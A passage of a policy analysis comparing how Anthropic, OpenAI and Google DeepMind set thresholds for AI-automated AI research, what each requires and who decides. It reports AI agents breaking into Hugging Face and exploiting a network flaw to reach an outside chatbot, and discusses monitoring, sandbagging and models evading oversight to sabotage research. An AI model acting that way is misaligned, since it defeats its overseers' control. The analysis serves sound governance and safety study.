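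Confidentiality could still leave the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data, under terms that let Anthropic redact what METR published. METR disclosed in the wider assessment accompanying the review that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

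### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic promises to delay AI development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that crosses the threshold.

Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Before going ahead, it must be able to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

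Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their protections before proceeding.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, so in that case Anthropic could go ahead without meeting its own recommendations for the industry. It would need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if its justification relied heavily on comparing its risks with those other developers create anyway. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

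A weaker promise applies at all times. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Williams and Freund point out that this arrangement reverses the previous default. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower level and promises more only if competitors do more or Anthropic has a clear lead.

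### Did the rewrite weaken the policy?

In the March 2025 version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment and the "affirmative case" that Anthropic had promised for models able to replace entry-level researchers.

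Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. Deploying without adequate safeguards would have broken a well-known pledge and attracted public scrutiny, perhaps regulation. They doubt that Anthropic would face the same reaction if it called the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified deployment anyway. They also worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will weaken them without becoming more open in return.

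Other critics accuse the company of breaking its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, responds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The original exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

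Karnofsky concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for this impression. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The exception weakens the charge that Anthropic broke a formal promise, but it doesn't excuse the company for letting people believe it had made a stronger one.

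Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so one company can't keep it low by restraining only itself. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

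Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. If Anthropic had left the pledge in place, it could have fallen behind by honouring it. Using the exception instead would have given it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the pledge openly and publish more about the risks.

Competition doesn't explain everything Anthropic left out, though. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval to deploy models above a certain level of ability. Neither would have been much of a burden. The competition argument also depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but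 acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

If the problem is collective, then by Anthropic's own logic it needs rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that the company was doing too little to obtain them. In November Amodei proposed US legislation that would include outside testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that the company asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve their successors.

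Anthropic has also slowed down on its own initiative. It postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had made clear in version 3.1 that it could pause whenever it saw fit. Its recent steps are evidence that it will sometimes hold back without a binding pledge, but because they are voluntary, it can reverse them. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

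## What does OpenAI's threshold say?

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for "AI Self-improvement", High and Critical, and only Critical can oblige OpenAI to stop developing a model. The framework took its current form on 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it, but had not published a new version by early December.

### High and Critical

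A model reaches High if it has the same effect as giving "every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Because this baseline is fixed, small gains from successive models can add up to High.

OpenAI's High threshold describes a fairly modest speed-up. Giving every researcher an assistant at most doubles the workforce, and these assistants are engineers who don't decide what to work on. Under the formula explained earlier, doubling research labour makes overall AI progress only about 20% faster, or less if the extra workers duplicate each other's work.

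A model reaches Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, which could appear before progress speeds up, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and this pace must continue "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3. At the faster pace, such a step would take about four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

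OpenAI could meet the lagging indicator without full automation. People could still choose every experiment, provided AI helped them move five times as fast. That would take an enormous amount of help. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 9x a year, with equal contributions from training compute and algorithms. To fit five years of that growth into one while training compute stays on its usual path, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast. If the exponent on labour is one half, this takes a labour uplift of 81x. With Greenblatt's estimates, which give more weight to labour and algorithms, it takes about 34x. These figures are rough because OpenAI counts model generations, not effective compute.

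There is no level between High and Critical, so a model that tripled the pace of progress would still be rated High unless it was also a superhuman researcher.

### What each level requires

OpenAI's only specific requirement for a model that reaches High in self-improvement is strong security. Staff get only the access to models and systems that their jobs require, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. Security staff are on call around the clock, testers simulate attacks, and outside auditors check the controls.

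OpenAI expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and it wants to have made "significant progress" toward them by the time a model reaches High. It doesn't specify how much progress would be enough.

Security controls mainly protect against thieves and insiders, and do less to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging the research it works on. In its cybersecurity category, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before a High model is used at large scale inside the company. The self-improvement category has no matching requirement. The gap is smaller in practice because the cybersecurity requirement already applies to leading models, which OpenAI has treated as High in that category since February 2026. A general rule also requires any High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk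 before deployment, and the framework covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The framework also requires a Critical model to have adequate safeguards throughout its development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so writing the standard isn't enough to comply. The framework doesn't contain that standard, but in April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

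The first model to reach Critical did so in cybersecurity, while the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework was still in force. OpenAI's response is the best available evidence of what "halt" means in practice. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. Partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, it also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run.

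OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. The halt was therefore a partial pause of a few weeks, during which the company wrote and applied stricter requirements.

A Critical rating in self-improvement could be harder to resolve than one in cybersecurity. OpenAI could check Astra's cyber safeguards by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests and by tempting it to attack nearby systems. But the danger OpenAI associates with Critical self-improvement is that new capabilities and risks will emerge too quickly for its oversight to catch them. Testing one model's behaviour can't show that the company will keep up with that model's successors.

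### From "model autonomy" to self-improvement

In the December 2023 framework, whose text AGORA reproduces, AI research was part of a broader category called "model autonomy", which also covered autonomous replication. The category had four levels, from Low to Critical.

A model was rated High if it could carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks in a company's working code that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a code change that trained a new model to edit code better. A model was rated Critical if it could replicate and support itself in the wild, steal its own weights, or conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI's example of autonomous research was finding and validating a method that doubled compute efficiency. It warned that a model capable of this "could set off an intelligence explosion".

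The 2025 version split model autonomy into three categories. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, while autonomous replication and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became research categories.

The split made self-improvement easier to assess separately, but it appears to have made the Critical threshold harder to reach. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a method that doubles compute efficiency is worth less than eight months of ordinary progress. An AI system that could find such a method by itself would not necessarily be superhuman or make progress five times as fast.

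The consequences of a High rating also changed. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI couldn't deploy a model that was still rated High after safeguards were applied, or continue developing one that was still rated Critical. OpenAI stopped re-scoring models with their safeguards on in 2025 and now calls that practice flawed. It instead rates what the underlying model can do, then judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

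### The five tests for a tracked risk

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes five tests. OpenAI briefly explains in the framework why it tracks self-improvement. The right-hand column is based on that explanation and on the risks OpenAI associates with the two levels.

| Test | What OpenAI requires | How self-improvement fits |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Faster research produces new capabilities and risks more quickly than OpenAI can find and control them |
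| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for harm | OpenAI uses evaluations for self-improvement that differ from its tests of replication and long-range autonomy |
| Severe | Thousands of people killed or seriously hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI expects severe consequences but considers them hard to predict |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about with the tools of about 2021 | OpenAI calls the risk net new |
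| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could prevent from following | OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable" |

Self-improvement meets some of these tests more easily than others. The causal path is plausible and fast automated research would be new, but severity is harder to establish because the harm has to come through another capability. OpenAI based the tests partly on Meta's framework, and Meta doesn't treat automated AI research as a threat in its own right.

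Measurability is the weakest part of the case for tracking this risk. OpenAI describes the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", but the measurability criterion requires evaluations closely tied to the harm. Tests can show that a model is good at research tasks without showing how much it speeds up a company's work. The strongest reason to track the risk is that an acceleration might be impossible to reverse once humans had lost control of it, so waiting for better measurements could be a serious mistake.

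### Is the threshold too late and too vague?

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, criticizes the Critical threshold on several grounds, mainly that it comes too late. If "several months" means six, and the pace immediately jumps to five times that of 2024, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator took effect. The critic rounds this up to three years. If "several months" means three, the figure is 15 months. A gradual climb to the fivefold pace would add to either total. The critic contrasts this with Anthropic's threshold, which requires only a doubling of the pace.

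The leading indicator is supposed to solve this problem. Training runs take months, so a superhuman researcher could exist for some time before it produced several generations of better models, and OpenAI would have to halt as soon as it recognised the system as one. The critic dismisses the indicator on the grounds that such a system would already be better than the best people in the field, which goes too far.

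The framework also allows for earlier action. OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical, and promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. With Astra, it acted before confirming the rating. But in that case cyber tests had pointed to a specific danger, and a forecast of several months of faster progress is much easier to dispute. The complaint is therefore right about the lagging indicator but less persuasive about the framework as a whole.

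The critic's objection to undefined terms is stronger. OpenAI doesn't specify how to compare one generational improvement with another, how many months are "several", or what a research agent must do to count as superhuman. The example of o1 and o3 helps only a little, because OpenAI doesn't explain whether to count from the end of training, the announcement or the release. OpenAI also noted in the framework that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often, sometimes without much new training. More frequent releases could look like faster progress even if each brought a smaller improvement.

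The post also suggests that measurement error could hide a fivefold acceleration. It cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly pretraining algorithms become more efficient, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That range spans a factor of about three, so a fivefold change should still be visible if researchers used the same method before and after, and a smaller change would be harder to detect. The better argument that the threshold is hard to measure is that many recent gains came from later stages of training, where measurements are less precise, and OpenAI hasn't chosen a measurement.

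The critic instead proposes a halt once METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher would take without AI to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The critic admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary, and estimated in May that models were about two years from reaching it. A fixed number would be easier to check than a "generational improvement" and could stop development before progress had sped up. But a time horizon depends on the tasks in the test. A model might pass two months on well-defined programming projects while still being poor at choosing research problems. Testers would also need many two-month tasks to measure a horizon that long.

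### Who decides?

OpenAI decides whether its own models have crossed the threshold. A Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Outside testing is optional. OpenAI promises to work with third parties only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". According to the May critique, the GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement. OpenAI's wording supports the complaint that it certifies itself. The lack of required outside testing matters most for self-improvement, where OpenAI's definitions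 leave so much to judgement.

OpenAI promises to publish test results for every tracked category and its reasoning for major deployments, although it can redact both. Employees can ask for summaries of the results and report possible violations. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they don't give outsiders a say in it.

There is also a dispute over whether the team that does the technical work still exists. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. In a job notice, OpenAI says Preparedness is hiring people to plan for accelerated AI development that "may culminate in recursive self-improvement".

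The critic's last objection is to what the post calls an "escape hatch", which allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a response to changes in the risk landscape. The company must first confirm that the landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

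These conditions make the exception narrower than "escape hatch" suggests, but OpenAI again decides whether it has met them. The reasoning also fits misuse better than misalignment. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's model, OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm, but a rival's carelessness doesn't make a misaligned model inside OpenAI any less dangerous.

### What the 2026 rewrite has changed

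So far, the rewrite has changed how OpenAI trains and monitors its models but not its threshold for self-improvement. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages its most serious risks. By 18 August, OpenAI wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It promised a revision covering safeguards during training as well as deployment, citing the Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities.

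*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible for the incident because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning and software tools to train or test a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring increases the computing power needed to run these models by roughly 20%.

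In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

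OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use a model for everyday work, it can access the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment beforehand and monitors everything it does.

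OpenAI needed these controls in September, when an agent in training used a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the task. OpenAI now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

These changes address some of what the High level leaves out, especially the danger that a misaligned model could sabotage research from inside the company. They also apply whether or not OpenAI thinks a model has reached High in self-improvement, so they depend less on a measurement that the company hasn't defined. But OpenAI can change operating practices more easily than a published threshold, and monitoring individual models doesn't limit how fast their successors arrive. The August and November posts don't define a generational improvement,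 set a Critical standard for self-improvement or give outsiders the power to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

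## What does Google DeepMind's threshold say, and how do the three compare?

Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and another for AI that can replace researchers, but it doesn't specify how large the speed-up has to be. Both appear in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, released on 17 April 2026, with the same wording as in version 3.0 from September 2025.

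### The acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for machine learning research and development (ML R&D) critical capability levels. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" once developers have used it to speed up their work and this has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost.

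A model reaches the acceleration level only after its use has sped up AI progress, so a model that could double the pace of research doesn't qualify until someone has used it to do so. Google doesn't specify how large the speedup must be, which historical period to compare it with, or how long it must last. It also doesn't specify whether "AI progress" means progress at Google or in the whole field, which matters because one company could speed up a great deal while the field speeds up only a little.

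The automation level depends on ability, so a model could reach it even if Google replaced no one. Its main ambiguity is the word "any". If the model must be able to replace whichever team Google picks, the level is close to Anthropic's replacement test, because some teams decide what to research. If one team is enough, a model could reach the level by being able to replace a team that does well-defined work, such as making code run faster on Google's chips. The stricter reading is more natural, and it fits better with the very strong security that Google recommends at this level. Google's cost condition is tighter than Anthropic's, which allows the models to cost up to five times as much as the staff.

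Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains why the company has two levels. Google identified four main dangers, which closely match the four routes from faster research to harm. It expects acceleration and automation to appear together, but thinks either could increase some of the dangers by itself. Google set the levels where its research suggested "a meaningful need for heightened mitigations". It didn't try to calculate how much harm a model at each level would cause, because there is no historical data to work from.

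### Security and deployment rules

For the acceleration level, Google recommends Security Level 3 on the RAND scale, which may include controls that require more than one person to access the model's weights, and barriers against copying data out of the company. For the automation level, it recommends Level 4, which may add isolated storage for the weights and stronger data-centre security. Both are higher than the "Level 2+" it recommends for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) had already singled out AI research for particularly high security in version 2 of the framework, introduced in February 2025.

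Google reasons that a thief could use such a model to build more powerful ones. It recommends no more than Level 3 security for the acceleration level because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems of models built into a company's workflows, which makes stolen weights less valuable by themselves. This argument is reassuring about criminal gangs, but less so about rival laboratories or states that already have their own researchers, chips and workflows.

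Google doesn't have to reach the recommended security levels. It can judge its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every leading developer had weak security, Google could therefore comply with its own rule by matching them. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google emphasises that the whole industry must adopt Level 4.

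The deployment rules are stricter. Before Google releases a model that has reached either level, or uses it internally for high-risk purposes, it must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case. The safeguards could include limits on what the model can access, monitoring, audits and further alignment training. An "appropriate governance function" must then find the remaining risk acceptable. These rules don't apply to further development, which requires only adequate security.

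*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gave two reasons for covering internal use: a model this skilled might act without direction, and developers would probably build it into how they make and deploy AI. Version 3.0 therefore applied the rules to "large scale" internal deployments.

Version 3.1 judges internal deployments by their purpose instead of their size. A deployment is now "high-risk" if it could enable severe harm, and Google's examples are automating AI research and building the company's security infrastructure. Purpose is a better guide to risk, because ten engineers who let a model edit its successor's training code create more risk than 10,000 employees who use it to summarise meetings. But outsiders could more easily check how many people use a model than whether Google has classified a use correctly.

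Google requires a safety case before high-risk internal use, but a model reaches the acceleration level only after internal use has sped up progress, so the safety case would come too late for the deployment that caused the speed-up. Google requires a full assessment of a new model's dangerous capabilities only before the first external release, by which time employees may have used it for months.

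Google has several ways to act earlier. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels, to flag a model that might reach one before the next full assessment. It can also use evidence about its own pace of research instead of relying only on tests. Google argues that nobody else is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a good guide to what its models can do. It also applies safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. But an alert doesn't guarantee new safeguards, because Google can move the alert threshold instead if it decides that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

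### Why the research domain now includes misalignment

In version 3.0, Google treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory area with two levels. A model would reach the first level if it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google couldn't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". It would reach the second if that danger remained even while Google monitored its outputs. Google called this part of the framework "illustrative only" and set no rules for deciding whether such a risk was acceptable.

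Version 3.1 combines misalignment and AI research into one domain. Google dropped the second misalignment level and kept the first almost word for word, but renamed it "Stealth and Situational Awareness" and made it a "tracked capability level".

Tracked capability levels are new in version 3.1 and are unrelated to OpenAI's tracked categories. A model reaches a tracked level when it could cause "significant but not severe" harm, and a critical level when the harm could be severe. Tracked levels have their own safeguards, while an alert threshold only signals that a model is nearing a critical level. Once a model reaches the stealth level, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, including the risk from internal use. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It doesn't require a safety case or recommend a specific security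 level at this stage. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

Google doesn't directly explain the merger in the framework. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, presumes that the two risks arise in similar ways and need similar safeguards. Google DeepMind's earlier Gemini 3 Pro report supports this, arguing that a misaligned model would need stealth and awareness of its situation to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. A model that does AI research already has access to code and experiments, so it would need only the ability to hide what it was doing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still covers both risks in one chapter, "Loss of Control".

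The merger leaves two gaps. The critical levels in the combined domain measure only research ability, so a model that could evade every monitor but contribute little to AI research would stay at the tracked level, however dangerous it was. Google also has no tracked level for research ability, so its framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's High threshold, which covers more modest help with AI research.

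Frontier Risk supports the tracked levels but calls the definition of the stealth level vague, because it's unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Google has five tests for stealth and eleven for situational awareness, but its framework doesn't specify what result would count as reaching the level.

### How the three frameworks compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
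|---|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Whether models could replace all its research staff, or whether progress has doubled | High: help equal to an engineer assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a fivefold pace for several months | Whether a model has substantially sped up AI progress, or could replace "any team" of AI researchers |
| Baseline for speed | The best sustained pace without much AI help, or the pace it would expect today without such help, whichever is faster | The pace in 2024 | "Historical rates", without dates |
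| Who decides | Anthropic, with outside review of some Risk Reports | The chief executive or a designee, with advice from an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | An "appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't name |
| What follows | Security and monitoring projects, and a delay in certain competitive situations | High: strong security. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security Level 3 or 4, or security that Google judges adequate; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

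The companies also differ in how they treat forecasts. Anthropic declared its threshold met based on expected future models. The day before, it had written in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card was about a single model and the declaration was about the direction of the company's research. Google couldn't declare its acceleration level reached based on a forecast, because the level requires a model that has already sped up progress. It could only take precautions early. OpenAI's framework is in between, since it rates individual models but requires extra safeguards for those the company forecasts will reach Critical.

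Of the three companies, Google is the least open about who makes decisions under its framework. It writes that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has procedures for escalating concerns. Frontier Risk objects that this doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when people inside the company disagree. In August 2026, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team will lose some of its access and independence. Outsiders don't know what part the team plays in decisions under the framework, so they can't tell whether the move changes who makes them.

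Google involves outside experts only "where required or appropriate". If a model reached a critical level and posed a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety, the company would "aim to share" relevant information with governments. Neither commitment gives anyone outside Google a say in whether a model has reached a critical level.

### One developer under all three frameworks

Suppose a developer's effective compute grew 9x a year throughout 2024 and would still grow at that rate without AI. With AI's help, it has grown 81x in the past year, and the pace is still rising. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, while people choose the projects and decide which results to trust because they are still better at both.

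This developer would meet Anthropic's acceleration test because progress is twice as fast as either of Anthropic's baselines, AI is plausibly responsible, and the trend points towards more acceleration. It wouldn't meet the replacement test, because the models can't do the work that people still do.

Under OpenAI's framework, the developer would be well past High, which requires much less than a doubling. But it wouldn't meet Critical's speed test. If a generational improvement took 20 weeks in 2024, it would now take ten, and Critical requires four. Critical's other criterion, a superhuman research agent, is harder to rule out. An AI system that can't choose good projects doesn't seem to be a superhuman scientist, but OpenAI hasn't defined the term, and someone could apply it to a system that designs and runs experiments better than any person once it has a topic.

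Google's acceleration level is too vague to determine whether this developer has reached it. Most people would call a doubling substantial, and in its Gemini 4 Argon report Google DeepMind looked for "significant end-to-end acceleration", which this developer has. But Google could require more than a doubling, or point out that the field as a whole hasn't sped up as much. On the stricter reading of "any team", the developer clearly hasn't reached the automation level. On the looser reading, it would reach that level if AI could do all the work of even one team at a similar cost.

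None of the three frameworks would automatically stop this developer from building its next model. Under Anthropic's policy, whether the developer had to delay would depend on its competitors. OpenAI's rules would require strong security and safeguards before deployment. Google's rules would restrict the research most directly, provided the company accepted that the model had reached the acceleration level. Any further use of the model to automate AI research would then need a safety case approved within the company.

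### How much further is fivefold than twofold?

OpenAI's fivefold test requires far more than two and a half times the research labour of Anthropic's doubling. In the earlier model, if algorithms supply half of progress and the exponent on labour is one half, doubling the pace takes a 9x uplift in labour and a fivefold pace takes 81x. The table extends the comparison to the other assumptions.

| Exponent on labour | Twofold, algorithms supply half of progress | Fivefold, algorithms supply half | Twofold, algorithms supply two-thirds | Fivefold, algorithms supply two-thirds |
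|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39x | about 1,500x | 21x | about 660x |
| 0.5 | 9x | 81x | 6.3x | 49x |
| 0.55 | 7.4x | 54x | 5.3x | 34x |
| 0.7 | 4.8x | 23x | 3.7x | 16x |

A developer that had just doubled its pace would therefore need to increase its uplift by a further factor of between four and 39 to reach five times its original pace. The factor is largest where labour contributes least to the pace, because each further gain in speed then takes a greater increase in labour.

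OpenAI also requires the fivefold pace to last for several months, and good ideas would become harder to find at a much faster rate during that time. In the 9x and 81x case, with the diminishing returns that Cunningham and colleagues assume, sustaining a doubled pace requires the uplift to triple every three months. Sustaining a fivefold pace requires it to grow 81-fold every three months, so an uplift that started at 81x would have to reach about 6,600x by the end of the first quarter.

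These numbers are only a rough guide, because they come from applying the formula far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. But no company could achieve that kind of growth by hiring. It would have to come from better models supplying ever more research labour, which is the self-reinforcing loop OpenAI is trying to detect. If the formula is even roughly right, a company would meet OpenAI's speed test only once that loop was well under way, but could meet Anthropic's test before the loop could sustain itself.

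If experiment compute limits progress more than the formula accounts for, a fivefold pace might be impossible without far more chips. A model could then reach Critical only by being a superhuman research agent, which is the indicator OpenAI has defined least clearly.

### Which other developers track the risk?

Among other companies, Amazon set a threshold for automated AI research in its February 2025 framework. Microsoft's framework from the same month covered the subject under a broader category for models that can complete expert-level tasks by themselves. METR found in its December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies that Meta had no separate threshold.

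xAI appears to give the risk less attention. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) divides the model's safety tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies and abilities with both helpful and harmful uses. None of these is specifically about AI research, although the tests for one model in September 2025 are weak evidence of the company's present policy.

METR's comparison covered twelve companies, none of them Chinese, so it doesn't show how the leading Chinese developers treat the risk. Google and Anthropic both argue that the strongest protections work only if the whole industry adopts them. If they are right, a developer that followed its own framework perfectly would still be exposed to the risk from developers that don't track automated AI research.

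## Why does NIST AI 600-1 not name this risk?

NIST AI 600-1, the US standards agency's guide to the risks of generative AI, covers only risks that were supported by evidence when NIST wrote it in 2024. At that time, automated AI research was mostly a forecast. NIST has not revised the guide since, although companies have handed much more of their research to AI.

### What the profile is for

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, the general guidance it had released that January. NIST published the companion in July 2024. Both documents have the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024 for the companion), but people usually call the companion NIST AI 600-1 or the generative AI profile. A profile adapts the general framework to one technology, sector or use.

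Both documents are voluntary. NIST wrote them for organisations that design, build, use or evaluate AI, so both a hospital that buys a chatbot and the company that trained the underlying model can use the profile. NIST describes twelve risks and suggests ways to manage them, such as keeping an inventory of AI systems or negotiating the right to evaluate a supplier's processes. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

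The twelve risks are easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (confident false statements); dangerous, violent or hateful content; loss of data privacy; environmental damage; harmful bias or homogenisation; human-AI configuration (how people and AI systems work together); threats to information integrity, such as disinformation; threats to information security; intellectual property infringement; obscene, degrading or abusive content; and value chain and component integration (the use of data, models and software from other suppliers).

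### The stated reason

NIST limits the profile to risks with an "existing empirical evidence base at the time this profile was written". It excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems", where GAI means generative AI. It also notes that some risks are still unknown, that the science of measuring AI is immature, and that future updates may add risks.

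NIST doesn't name the risks it set aside under this rule, but it is easy to infer that automated AI research was one of them. OpenAI's December 2023 warning about an intelligence explosion concerned a future model, and in mid-2024 Anthropic's staff were still using chatbots only for short pieces of code.

However, NIST did not exclude all future risks. It begins its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with "In the future" and acknowledges that existing tools lack some of the abilities it describes. It cites research that found language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did.

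NIST therefore seems to have counted a risk as having an "evidence base" if researchers had studied it, even if their results were reassuring. Automated AI research had much less of this kind of evidence in mid-2024. METR's trial of how AI affected software developers' speed, for example, took place in early 2025.

### Other likely reasons

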